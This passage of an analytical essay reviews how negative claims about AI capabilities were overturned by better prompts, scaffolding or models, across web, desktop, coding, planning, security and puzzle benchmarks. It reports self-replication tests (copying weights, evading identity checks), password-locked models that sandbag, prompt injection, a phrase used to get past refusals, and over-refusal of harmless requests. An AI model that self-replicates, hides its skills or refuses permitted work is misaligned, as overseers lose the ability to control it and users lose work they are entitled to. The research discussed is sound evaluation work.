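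| OSWorld (desktop programs) | 12.2%, April 2024 | 72.4% | 75.0%, March 2026, revised version |
| SWE-bench (software repair) | 2.0%, October 2023 | Not measured | 93.9%, April 2026, vetted subset |
| TravelPlanner (trips) | 0.6%, February 2024 | Not measured | 95.6%, January 2025, with feedback from a checker |

The later scores come from altered versions of the tests or different rules, so the table exaggerates some of the gains. Except on TravelPlanner, the gains are still far too large for these differences to be the main explanation.

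The 10.6% on WebArena, which the survey *Evaluating Large Language Models* (2023) also reports, was the score of an agent built on GPT-4. Zhou and colleagues soon found that an instruction in their prompt to say when a task was impossible had lowered its score. With that instruction, GPT-4 gave up on more than half of the tasks that were possible. Deleting it raised the score from 11.7% to 14.4%, which means the same model completed almost a quarter more tasks.

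In January 2025, OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent scored 58.1% on WebArena. This was partly due to post-training aimed at the skill, since OpenAI had trained it specifically to operate a screen with a mouse and keyboard. By March 2026, GPT-5.4 scored 67.3% on a version of the benchmark with corrected tasks and grading, 11 points below the computer science students in the original study. Models released since then are considerably stronger, so the gap may well have closed.

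OSWorld, by Xie and colleagues, gives an agent 369 tasks in ordinary desktop programs, such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a setting in an email program. GPT-4V completed about 5% of the tasks from screenshots alone, and about 12% when it also received a text description of what was on the screen. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 14.9%, or 22.0% when allowed more steps. GPT-5.4 passed the human baseline in March 2026 with 75.0%, about two years after the benchmark appeared. This overturns the claim that models use a desktop worse than people, although the human score comes from the original tasks and the model's from a repaired set.

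### How much came from the software around the model?

SWE-bench is the best benchmark for separating the effects of models from those of scaffolding. Jimenez and colleagues collected 2,294 real bug reports and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a report and the project's code, and has to change the code to resolve the report. A program applies the change and runs tests, including some that failed until the project's own developers solved the problem. There is no separate human score, but people had already solved every problem.

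At first, the models had no way to explore the code. A search program picked out files that seemed relevant, and the model had to write the whole change in one go. Claude 2 solved 1.96% of the tasks this way. GPT-4 Turbo, a later model, solved 1.3%.

In 2024, Yang and colleagues built SWE-agent, a harness that lets a model search the project, open files, edit them and run code. They designed its commands for a language model rather than a person. For example, the file viewer shows about a hundred lines at a time, and the editor rejects changes that would break the program's syntax. With SWE-agent, GPT-4 Turbo solved 12.5% of the tasks, more than nine times as many as before.

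On a smaller set of 300 tasks, GPT-4 Turbo solved 2.7% with the search program, 11.0% when it could work through an ordinary command line, and 18.0% with SWE-agent. So letting the model act and see the results added about eight percentage points, and SWE-agent's specially designed commands added another seven.

Later gains came mostly from better models. The SWE-agent team also made a minimal harness that gives a model only a command line, and used it to test many models on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that software engineers had checked for flaws. GPT-4o solved about 22% of them, and Claude Opus 4.5, released a year and a half later, solved about 74%. More elaborate setups did only slightly better at the time. According to *The November Revolution*, the top scores on this subset rose from the low 70s to nearly 80% during November 2025. In April 2026, Anthropic reported 93.9%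 for Claude Mythos Preview.

The first SWE-bench result therefore partly reflected a bad harness. A reader in late 2023 could not have known how much of the 2% was due to the models, but within months the same generation of models scored several times higher with better harnesses. Still, no harness brought GPT-4 anywhere near the scores of 2026.

Scaffolding, the instructions and tools given to a model, still helps strong models. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes two weeks of work on the scaffolding for one leading model, which raised its score on a set of cybersecurity tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. The improved setup also needed only about 13% as many tokens as the ordinary one to reach a 25% success rate. A tester with a fixed token budget could therefore have reported that the model failed a task it would have completed with better scaffolding.

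### Travel plans and outside checks

In *TravelPlanner*, Xie and colleagues asked agents to plan trips of three to seven days. An agent had to look up flights, hotels, restaurants and sights, then write a plan that stayed within the budget and followed rules such as not visiting the same restaurant twice. Human annotators had made sure that each request had at least one valid plan. GPT-4 Turbo produced a valid plan for 0.6% of the requests.

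Part of the difficulty was gathering the information. When the researchers gave GPT-4 Turbo everything it needed, it produced a valid plan 4.4% of the time, which was still very poor. More capable models did not immediately do much better. In early 2025, o1-preview got about 12% right in a single attempt with the information supplied.

Two teams then reached high scores with old models. In 2024, Hao and colleagues had GPT-4 translate each request into a formal problem for a solver, a program that searches for a solution satisfying every rule. This produced valid plans for 93.9% of requests. In January 2025, Lee and colleagues at Google DeepMind had Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small and cheap model, write many candidate plans. A program identified the rules each plan broke, and the model revised and combined the best plans. Gemini 1.5 Flash succeeded 5.6% of the time in a single attempt. Picking the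 best of many independent attempts raised this to 55.6%, and the full method reached 95.6%.

These results support Kambhampati's view, since both methods pair a language model with an outside checker, much as he recommended. Both also require someone to write all the rules as code. That was possible for the benchmark, whose own grading relies on coded rules, but a real traveler may not know all her preferences until she sees a plan that violates one. The claim that agents cannot plan such trips held for the models of 2024 working alone, but failed once even a weak model had a reliable way to find its mistakes.

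### METR's autonomy tests

Safety researchers were interested in long tasks because an agent that could earn money, obtain computers and copy itself onto them might be very hard to shut down. In 2023, METR, then called ARC Evals, tested for the beginnings of this ability in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*. It gave four simple agents 12 tasks, which ranged from looking up information to running a phishing campaign and fine-tuning a language model. The agents could run commands on a computer and use a web browser. They completed only the easiest tasks, though they made some progress on harder ones.

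The result did not depend entirely on METR's agent software. *Reproducing ARC Evals' recent report on language model agents* describes comparable results from a new agent that a researcher wrote. But both agents were basic. One reader got a publicly available agent to work out the email addresses of a company's employees in about 20 minutes, and argued that a moderately technical person could solve almost all the tasks with public models. METR's team replied that its report was meant to set out a method and did not claim that the tasks were beyond GPT-4.

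METR's finding is still true of the four agents it described in 2023, but METR said from the start that it was no reason to expect later agents to be safe. Its report warned readers that fine-tuning could produce much more competent agents, even if the fine-tuning wasn't aimed at these tasks. METR also said that the results gave little assurance about the next generation of models unless someone also tested those models during their training.

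Later agents did much better on comparable tasks. *RepliBench*, a benchmark from 2025, breaks self-replication down into 86 tasks in 20 groups, such as renting a server, copying a model's weights out of a protected system and keeping a copy running. *RepliBench* tested five frontier models and found that they could already do many of the parts, but still struggled to pass the identity checks that banks and cloud companies require and to set up copies that would survive for long. AISI found that on 11 of the groups, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models in summer 2025 succeeded more than 60% of the time.

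AISI nevertheless judged that these models were unlikely to replicate themselves in real conditions. Both statements can be true because a model must succeed at every stage of a long task. If replication took five stages and a model succeeded at each 60% of the time, it would complete all five about 8% of the time (0.6⁵), assuming the stages are independent and it gets one attempt at each. The weakest stage matters most, because a model that can never pass an identity check will fail however good it is at the other stages, unless it finds a way around the check.

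The same problem appeared in AISI's cybersecurity tests. By 2025, the best models completed half of the individual tasks suited to an apprentice, up from less than 9% in late 2023. But in a simulated network where an attack had to succeed at several stages, they mostly completed only the easiest stage. Then in April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed a 32-step attack on a different simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts. Nobody was defending that network, so it was an easier target than a well-run company.

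Models made similar progress on software work. AISI found that their success rate on tasks that take a person about an hour rose from less than 5% in late 2023 to more than 40% in 2025. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the length of task agents complete half the time had doubled about every seven months for six years. By November 2026, METR had trouble measuring these capabilities, which the full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) describes as "getting harder to measure".

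### Research tasks at OpenAI

One way around the shortage of hard tests is to measure how well agents do real work. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* presented estimates of how often the company's agents complete tasks from its researchers without anyone stepping in.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

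These figures depend on the mix of tasks as well as on how good the agents are. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's caution that its researchers may have changed what they ask agents to do. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models and serve them to users. If a lab gave its agents only these two kinds of work, and the share of monitoring tasks rose from a tenth to a half, the average success rate would rise from about 30% to 52% even if the agents hadn't improved.

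The bias could also hide some of the progress, because people who see agents succeed tend to give them harder work. Success more than doubled on the longer tasks too, so real improvement is likely, but we can't tell from these numbers how much of the rise it accounts for. Testing the October agents on a fixed sample of the March tasks would have shown how much.

Anthropic's own measure shows a similar trend. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude "led" a task if it did most of the work from a broad request while a person supervised, which is a looser standard than finishing the task unaided. The ratings came partly from Claude itself.

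An agent that fails to finish a task alone may still be useful. In OpenAI's survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team's headcount to keep access to frontier agents for three months. The Rundown AI notes that OpenAI's researchers also complained about the agents' poor judgment and "AI slop". Both responses make sense if agents save a lot of time on work that someone then has to check.

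People have already begun to treat the low figure for serving code as evidence for a broader claim. The full headline of Udinmwen (2026), *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, on the news site TechRadar, includes the claim that agents "stumble on core software engineering". OpenAI's 25% concerns one specialized kind of programming at one company, where a small inefficiency can be very expensive. It seems inconsistent with scores above 90% on SWE-bench Verified only if both are taken as measures of programming in general.

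## How often did the failure lie in the prompt, the tools or the test?

Testers can often find out why a model failed by changing one thing and testing the same model again. If the score rises, the first result understated what the model could do. Changing only the instructions nearly doubled GPT-5's measured persuasiveness and turned a small model from a losing Diplomacy player into a winning one. A different setup raised GPT-6.2 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by 30 points.

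Such cases can't show how common the problem is, because researchers mostly rerun tests they already suspect are flawed. Better evidence comes from retests of whole groups of tasks chosen because models did badly on them. In the best-known example, a better prompt removed about two-thirds of one model's failures and about a quarter of another's.

### Writing out the steps

BIG-Bench is a 2022 collection of more than 200 language tasks. The best models of the time already beat the average human rater on 65% of them, according to *A Survey on In-context Learning* (2023). In *Challenging BIG-Bench Tasks and Whether Chain-of-Thought Can Solve Them* (2022), Suzgun and colleagues picked out 23 tasks on which no model had done so, such as working out dates and evaluating logical expressions. These were not all of the failures, because the selection also left out tasks that had too few examples,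 lacked human scores or were hard to grade automatically, according to *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023).

Suzgun and colleagues put a few solved examples before every question. When the examples gave only the answers, OpenAI's Codex beat the average human rater on 5 of the 23 tasks. When the examples also showed the reasoning, Codex wrote out its own steps and beat the average rater on 17. The same change took Google's PaLM from 6 tasks to 10. The prompt was therefore responsible for 12 of Codex's 18 failures, but only 4 of PaLM's 17. A tester with access only to PaLM would have thought the prompt mattered much less.

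The examples seem to have helped mainly by getting the model to write something out before it answered, rather than by teaching it how to do the tasks. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* replaced the reasoning in the examples with reasoning that made no logical sense, and the improvement was about as large. Codex therefore probably had most of the necessary skill already.

The average human rater set a modest standard, and Codex still scored more than 20 points below the best raters. Some of the tasks were also easier than they looked. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025) notes that in a task about recognizing shapes from drawing commands, the answer is "triangle" whenever there are three line commands. A model that used this pattern could score well without working out any shapes. Flawed tests can therefore overstate ability as well as understate it.

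Chain-of-thought prompting doesn't always help. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), which introduced the method, suggests that it helps most when the task takes several steps, the model is large, and larger models do hardly any better than smaller ones with an ordinary prompt. The last condition makes a flat trend weaker evidence of a limit, because a task on which size doesn't seem to help may be one where a different prompt would.

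### Tasks on which larger models did worse

Some tasks looked even less promising, because scores fell as models grew. In 2022, the Inverse Scaling Prize offered money for tasks of this kind and gave awards to eleven. In one of them, the model has to treat numbers as text, without calculating, and give the first digit of 998+109. The right answer is 9, but a model that does the sum gets 1107 and answers 1.

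Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, first ran the original prompts on PaLM, whose largest version had used about five times as much training computation as any model in the contest. Scores still fell steadily with model size on only four of the eleven tasks. On six, they fell and then recovered, and on one they rose throughout. This change came from testing a larger model with the same prompts, so it doesn't show whether the prompts were at fault.

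Wei and colleagues then kept the PaLM models the same and added one solved example to each prompt. The number of tasks with steadily falling scores went from four to zero. Scores on three of those four tasks now fell and then recovered, and scores on the fourth were flat.

The improvement was smaller than that suggests. With one solved example, the largest PaLM model was still worse than the smallest, or not much better, on six of the tasks. Adding written-out reasoning to the example usually helped a lot more. Models of every size then got nearly all the answers right on a task that tests a basic rule of logic. On the task about treating numbers as text, only the largest model improved, and only by about 6 points.

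Wei and colleagues suspect, but didn't test, that these tasks contain a distraction, such as a sum that invites calculation. In their explanation, small models can't do the sum, medium-sized ones do it when they shouldn't, and the largest can ignore it. The researchers also point out that most users don't put solved examples in their prompts, so the original results may still have described what people got from these models. Whether larger models do worse on these tasks depends on both the prompt and the range of sizes.

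Trends can also turn from better to worse. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), the paper about the contest, reports that as models got larger, they first got better at resisting prompt injection and then got worse. In prompt injection, a model follows instructions hidden in text it is only supposed to process.

### Meta's security tests

GPT-4 Turbo's jump from 5% to 71% with new scaffolding was on security tests that Meta published in April 2024. The tests, described in *CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024), measured whether models could exploit flaws in short programs. Most models failed to solve them completely, and the paper concluded that more research was needed before models could exploit such flaws on their own.

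Two months later, Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security team, reran the tests with a system called Naptime, which gave the models tools, room to reason and more attempts. The table shows average scores on one of the two kinds of test they tried. Only a model's best attempt counts, and a perfect score is 1.00.

| Model | Original prompt, 1 attempt | Original prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
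|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |

For GPT-4 Turbo, the tools helped much more than the extra attempts. Twenty attempts with the original prompt earned only partial credit, and Glazunov and Brand expected the score to level off at around 0.50 with more. The tools barely helped GPT-3.5 Turbo, probably because it couldn't use them reliably. The weaker models also struggled partly because the prompt didn't tell them what the task was. When Glazunov and Brand added a sentence explaining the goal, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score rose from 0.26 to 0.72.

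The results on the other kind of test are less clear. GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 0.16 to 0.76. Google's summary instead compares the 0.76 with an earlier score of 0.24, which wasn't GPT-4 Turbo's. Some of the gain came from a more reliable check for success, which doubled the model's score to 0.32 with the original prompt and no tools. Glazunov and Brand then found that some of the problems had an unintended easy solution. Without it, the score of 0.76 fell to 0.55. On this corrected version, Naptime raised the score only from 0.26 to 0.32 in a single attempt, but from 0.32 to 0.55 over 20 attempts.

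Meta's claim was therefore qualified within two months, without a new model. But Glazunov and Brand thought models still needed substantial progress to affect the work of professional security researchers. In these tests, GPT-4 Turbo was always told that a short program contained a flaw, whereas much of a professional's work is deciding where to look.

### How much training is a better prompt worth?

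A gain of 12 tasks on one benchmark is hard to compare with a gain of 0.69 on another. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit. Suppose a model trained with computation C reaches a certain score with an improvement, such as a better prompt. If a model without the improvement would need computation C′ to reach the same score, the improvement's compute-equivalent gain is C′/C. A gain of 5 means that the improvement raised the score as much as training with five times the computation would have.

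Chain-of-thought prompting gives a simple example. On GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math problems, the version of PaLM with 62 billion parameters did better with chain-of-thought than the version with 540 billion did without it. A standard estimate of training computation is 6 × parameters × training tokens. Google trained both versions on 780 billion tokens:

- 62 billion parameters: 6 × (62 × 10⁹) × (780 × 10⁹) ≈ 2.9 × 10²³ operations
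- 540 billion parameters: 6 × (540 × 10⁹) × (780 × 10⁹) ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations

The ratio is about 8.7, which Davidson and colleagues round to 9. The true gain is somewhat higher, because the smaller model beat the larger one. If developers increased training computation fivefold every year, they would need about 16 months to get the same benefit from training alone. The prompt required no training, but it made each answer use up to ten times as much computation.

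Most of the improvements that Davidson and colleagues studied had a gain above 5, and many had one above 20. When an improvement required extra training, that training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original. So anyone with access to a model's weights, and often anyone who can write a prompt, may be able to get results that its developer didn't see.

These numbers are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments themselves, and most of the papers they drew on introduced a new method, so the examples in those papers probably favor it. The gain also depends heavily on the task. Toolformer, a model trained to use tools, had a gain above 20 on questions about facts and math but no significant gain in translation, even though one of its tools was a translator. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the chain-of-thought estimate with newer models, they found smaller gains.

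The measure also fails when a model can't attempt a task without the improvement, as with operating laboratory equipment, because there is no baseline score to compare against. Negative claims are often about such tasks.

### Skills that researchers hid on purpose

Testers can't be sure they have drawn out a model's best performance, however many prompts and tools they try. Researchers can get around this by hiding a skill in a model themselves, so that they know it is there and can check which methods find it.

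For *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models with about 7 billion parameters to give good answers only when the prompt contained a password. Without the password, the models imitated a much weaker model. The team did this for writing code, solving math problems, explaining mistakes in code and answering multiple-choice questions. They then tried to recover the skills by training the models further without the password.

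| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| One good demonstration | Often recovered most of the skill in tasks with long answers |
| A few hundred good demonstrations | Recovered most of the skill on multiple-choice questions |
| Demonstrations by a weaker model | Recovered only part of the skill, no matter how many the team used |
| Rewards for correct answers, starting from fairly poor answers | Often recovered most of the skill |
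| Rewards for correct answers, starting from very poor answers | Recovered little or nothing in some cases |

The last method failed because it needs some correct answers to reward, and a locked model that imitated a very weak one almost never produced any on math problems.

Training a model on demonstrations from one subject often unlocked other subjects too, even when each had its own password. But the model had to see good examples of something that had been locked. Training on an unrelated subject didn't work well.

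Demonstrations are least likely to exist for the skills that worry people most, because nobody can demonstrate a task that is beyond every human and every earlier model. Greenblatt and colleagues apply this point to Anthropic's safety tests of Claude 3. Those tests tried to draw out dangerous skills by training the model on demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude. If the new model was much better than the old one, the training may have revealed only part of what it could do.

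Hofstätter and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, made the skill harder to recover by training a password-locked model further, so that its internal activity as well as its answers changed when the password was missing. On multiple-choice questions, good prompts still recovered the skill, but steering, which directly alters a model's internal activity as it runs, did not. On code, only further training worked. A tester who used only prompts would have wrongly reported that the model couldn't write the code.

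*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes a way to recover part of a hidden skill from both kinds of model without demonstrations or training. The tester writes the first words of the model's answer and lets the model continue. This is the first stage of a method that then compares the model's internal activity with and without those words to help identify the components that may be holding the skill back.

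Researchers disagree about how far these results apply to ordinary models. According to *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), password-locked models have proved so easy to unlock that a successful method may show only that the lock was weak. Greenblatt and colleagues found some support for this in an experiment with very small models, in which those that learned the password from the start of training took two to four times as many examples to unlock as those that learned it later. They also note that a real hidden skill may be less well developed than one that researchers deliberately trained into a model.

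The evidence is therefore more useful for ruling methods out than for approving them. If prompting can miss a skill that researchers put into a model themselves, it can probably miss others. But the success of further training on these models doesn't guarantee that it would find every skill in a model whose abilities nobody knows in advance.

### Broken tasks in SWE-bench

Sometimes the model gives a good answer and the test marks it wrong. This happened often enough on SWE-bench that OpenAI worked with the benchmark's creators to make a cleaner version. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that OpenAI hired 93 software developers to review 1,699 of the 2,294 tasks, with three people checking each one. They found that 38.3% of the tasks described the problem too vaguely and 61.1% had tests that might reject a correct solution. Many had both faults. OpenAI removed every task with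 a serious problem, which was 68.3% of those reviewed. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 of the remaining tasks.

GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the full benchmark to 33.2% on the cleaned-up subset. OpenAI found that scores also rose when it compared only tasks of similar difficulty, so easier tasks are probably not the whole explanation.

The two scores also give a rough idea of how much the faulty tasks lowered GPT-4o's result. If the reviewed tasks are typical of the whole benchmark, about 32% of it is sound. GPT-4o solved a third of the sound tasks, which accounts for about 10.5 of its 16 points. The remaining 5.5 points came from the other 68%, so it solved about 8% of the faulty tasks. At least some of the faulty tasks were therefore possible to pass, but GPT-4o was about four times as likely to get credit on a sound one.

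The faulty tasks therefore cut GPT-4o's score roughly in half. They can't be the main reason the first models solved only 2% of SWE-bench, since even double or triple that score would still be very low.

### The Illusion of Thinking

The most widely publicized dispute over a faulty test began in June 2025 with an Apple paper, *The Illusion of Thinking*. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose size they could increase step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Another was River Crossing, in which actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.

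The models had to write out every move, and one illegal move made the whole answer wrong. On every puzzle, accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size, which for some models was around 8 disks in the Tower of Hanoi. Near that size, the models also began to reason less, even though they had plenty of tokens left. They did no better when the prompt included a procedure for solving the puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current methods might be running into "fundamental barriers" to general reasoning.

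Lawsen (2025) replied to Apple within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written mostly by Claude Opus. Its strongest point was about River Crossing. Apple used a three-person boat in all the larger puzzles, but with a boat that size, no solution exists for six or more pairs. A model that correctly said so would have scored zero, so the claim was faulty for those puzzles.

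Lawsen also argued that the models had run out of room to write their answers, but this explains less of the failure. At about 10 tokens per move, Apple's limit of 64,000 tokens was enough for 12 disks (4,095 moves, or about 41,000 tokens) but not for 13 (8,191 moves, or about 82,000). A solution for 8 disks takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen conceded that the models failed well before the limit and suggested that they were choosing to stop. In one replication, a model wrote that it would leave out the remaining moves "to avoid making this too long".

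In a later version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks, but they defended the other results. In Tower of Hanoi with 8 disks, which takes 255 moves, the first illegal move typically came around move 40 or 50. This is a good reply to the objection that the models merely stopped early, because stopping early would leave a correct but incomplete list of moves. Most models also failed at River Crossing with only three pairs, which takes 11 moves.

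Two retests support Apple on the question of length. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek models on the Tower of Hanoi and found no cut-off answers. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, so it never had to write a long answer. It still began to fail at around 8 disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse, because they often moved the same disks back and forth without making progress.

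On River Crossing, Gemini 2.5 Pro did far better than Apple's results suggested. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave it only solvable puzzles, it solved some with as many as 100 pairs, though these used a boat for four, which makes them easier. The hardest puzzles had just four or five pairs and a boat for three. Gemini also had little trouble with the smallest puzzles, including the size at which Apple's models had mostly failed. Apple hadn't tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the difference could be due to the model and not the test.

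### Can a model solve a puzzle by writing a program?

Lawsen asked some of the same models to write a short program that prints the moves for the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, instead of listing the 32,767 or more moves themselves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 and others did this with very high accuracy, though Lawsen ran too few trials to give a reliable figure.

Shojaee and colleagues objected that programs for this puzzle are common in training data, so a model could write one from memory without understanding it. They compared this to a student using software in an exam meant to test integration by hand. The comparison is reasonable for a test of how well a model can follow a procedure without help. But a test of what a model can get done should let it write the program, since a person would also use one to list 32,767 moves.

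*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) showed that language models could also produce the full list of moves. The models solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. They were fairly small, had no built-in reasoning, and produced only one move per call. For each move, the system kept generating answers until one was ahead of all the others by a set number of votes. It threw out answers that were badly formatted or looked unreliable in other ways.

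Voting works extremely well when errors are independent. If a model gives the right move with probability p, and there is only one wrong move it might give instead, then the right move wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

Without voting, a model that is right 99% of the time would have essentially no chance of getting through a million moves. With a lead of three votes, the chance of choosing a wrong move is about one in a million, so the system has roughly a 34% chance of finishing without an error. With a lead of four votes, this rises to about 99%.

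The system shows that many calls to such models can together complete a long task, even when one model working alone would make too many errors to finish it. But the researchers had already divided the task into single moves, which is rarely done for a real project, so the result doesn't show that a model can solve the puzzle alone.

The 2025 models made mistakes on the Tower of Hanoi long before they ran out of space, and this part of Apple's result survived the criticism. But the result didn't show that systems built on those models couldn't solve the larger puzzles.

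### Refusals that look like inability

A model may also fail a task because it refuses to try it. This is most likely on tests of dangerous skills, where developers have trained it to refuse. If a model refuses 60% of the tasks and solves half of the rest, its score is 20%. Someone who reads that score as a measure of skill will think the model is much weaker than it is.

Models sometimes refuse harmless requests too. Bhatt and colleagues measured this with the false refusal rate, the share of harmless prompts that a model rejects as dangerous. They wrote cybersecurity prompts that sound suspicious but have legitimate uses, and found that many models answered most of them while still rejecting most of the dangerous requests. But they measured these refusals on a separate set of questions, so we can't tell from the rate how much refusals lowered the scores on Meta's tests of exploiting software.

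A model's refusal is weak evidence that it lacks a skill, because people can often get around the refusal. Greenblatt and colleagues cite a growing body of work in which safety training only hid a skill, and users recovered it with clever prompts or a little further training. The phrase that Hagendorff added to stop ChatGPT from refusing the burglar task is a mild example of such a prompt. Testers can avoid the problem by using a version of the model without its usual safeguards, as AISI did in its July 2026 security test, but outside researchers usually don't have access to one.

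Other kinds of giving up are harder to spot because a program that only checks the final answer would record them as ordinary failures. GPT-4 declared more than half of the achievable tasks in WebArena impossible because of one instruction in its prompt, and some models stopped listing moves in the Tower of Hanoi to save space.

### Larger budgets

Even with a good prompt and a sound test, a score depends on how many attempts and tokens the tester allows. Shojaee and colleagues compared models with and without built-in reasoning, giving both the same total number of tokens. On an established set of math problems, the ordinary models could make many short attempts and caught up with the reasoning models. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models pulled ahead. On the largest puzzles, neither kind succeeded at any budget the researchers tried.

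*PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) compared the "thinking" and "non-thinking" modes of three AI systems on 149 logic puzzles. The thinking mode scored higher in all three, by 59.7% to 29.5% for ChatGPT, and by 58.4% to 48.3% and 54.4% to 46.3% for the other two. A company may use different models for the two modes, so the extra tokens that the thinking mode generates may not fully explain the gaps.

More thinking didn't help on every puzzle. In the system with the smallest gap, the thinking mode solved 37 puzzles that the other mode missed, but missed 25 that the other mode solved. Counting a puzzle as solved if either mode got it right would raise that system's score from 54% to 71%. Some of this gain comes from having a second attempt, but a tester who used only the thinking mode, which scored higher, would have missed nearly a quarter of the puzzles the system could solve.

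Larger budgets can help most on long tasks. In Google's 2024 security tests, doubling the number of steps allowed per attempt raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score on the original version of the second kind of test from 0.60 to 0.76. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens per attempt improved performance on simulated networks by as much as 59%. The gains showed no sign of leveling off at 100 million tokens, so a failure even at that budget, the largest in the study, didn't establish that a model could not do the task.

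## How long do negative claims last?

The 19 claims below come from earlier sections. Each counts as a claim about the best models of its day, because a statement about one model's score on one test stays true even after later models do better. A plus sign marks claims that still hold, with months counted to 6 December 2026.

| Claim | Published | Model tested | Contradicted | Months | Main cause | Verdict |
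|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models can't reliably handle second-order deception | Jul 2023 | GPT-4 | Jul 2023 | 0 | Prompting | Qualified |
| Models lack the skills for even simple scheming | Aug 2024 | GPT-4o | Sep 2024 | 1 | New model | Overturned |
| Models can't exploit flaws in short programs on their own | Apr 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | Jun 2024 | 2 | Scaffolding | Qualified |
| Models play chess worse than a weak amateur | Sep 2025 | o3 | Nov 2025 | 2 | New model | Overturned |
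| Models trail the average person on 23 BIG-Bench tasks | Jun 2022 | Best of early 2022 | Oct 2022 | 4 | Prompting | Qualified |
| Models can't solve large Tower of Hanoi puzzles | Jun 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Nov 2025 | 5 | Scaffolding | Qualified |
| Models persuade no better than people | Dec 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Jun 2026 | 6 | New model | Overturned |
| Models can't solve ARC-AGI-3 games that people solve | Mar 2026 | Best of early 2026 | Nov 2026 | 8 | New model | Overturned |
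| Chatbots persuade no better than campaign ads | May 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Mar 2026 | 10 | New model | Overturned |
| Models can't plan a valid trip | Feb 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | Jan 2025 | 11 | Scaffolding | Qualified |
| AI persuasion is near its ceiling | Jun 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | Jul 2025 | 13 | Several | Qualified |
| Models use a desktop worse than people | Apr 2024 | GPT-4V | Mar 2026 | 23 | New model | Overturned |
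| Models can't solve block-stacking puzzles | Jun 2022 | GPT-3 | Sep 2024 | 27 | New model | Overturned |
| Models always lose simple board games to a search program | Feb 2024 | GPT-4 | Aug 2026 | 30 | New model | Qualified |
| Models lose to a superhuman poker program | Mar 2026 | GPT-5.3 | – | 9+ | – | Standing |
| Personal information makes models only slightly more persuasive | Jul 2025 | GPT-4.5 | – | 17+ | – | Standing |
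| Models lack the stealth to do severe harm by scheming | May 2025 | Best of early 2025 | – | 19+ | – | Standing |
| Models play nine little-known games worse than people | Jun 2024 | GPT-4 | – | 30+ | – | Standing |
| Models use websites worse than people | Jul 2023 | GPT-4 | – | 41+ | – | Standing |

### When the clock starts and stops

A claim's lifespan here is the time from its first publication to the first published result that contradicts it. Using other dates would give different lifespans. For example, the claim about campaign ads lasted ten months by this measure, but the chatbots beat a video in August 2025, three months after the claim appeared. The table uses a model's release date for the end of the chess claim and the start of the poker claim because no better date is available.

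A claim's lifetime ends when a result crosses the claim's threshold, which is often a human score. It also ends when the claim is only qualified, since anyone relying on it would want to know. For trip planning, the lifetime ends with the method in which the model wrote the plans itself, not the earlier one in which a solver did the searching.

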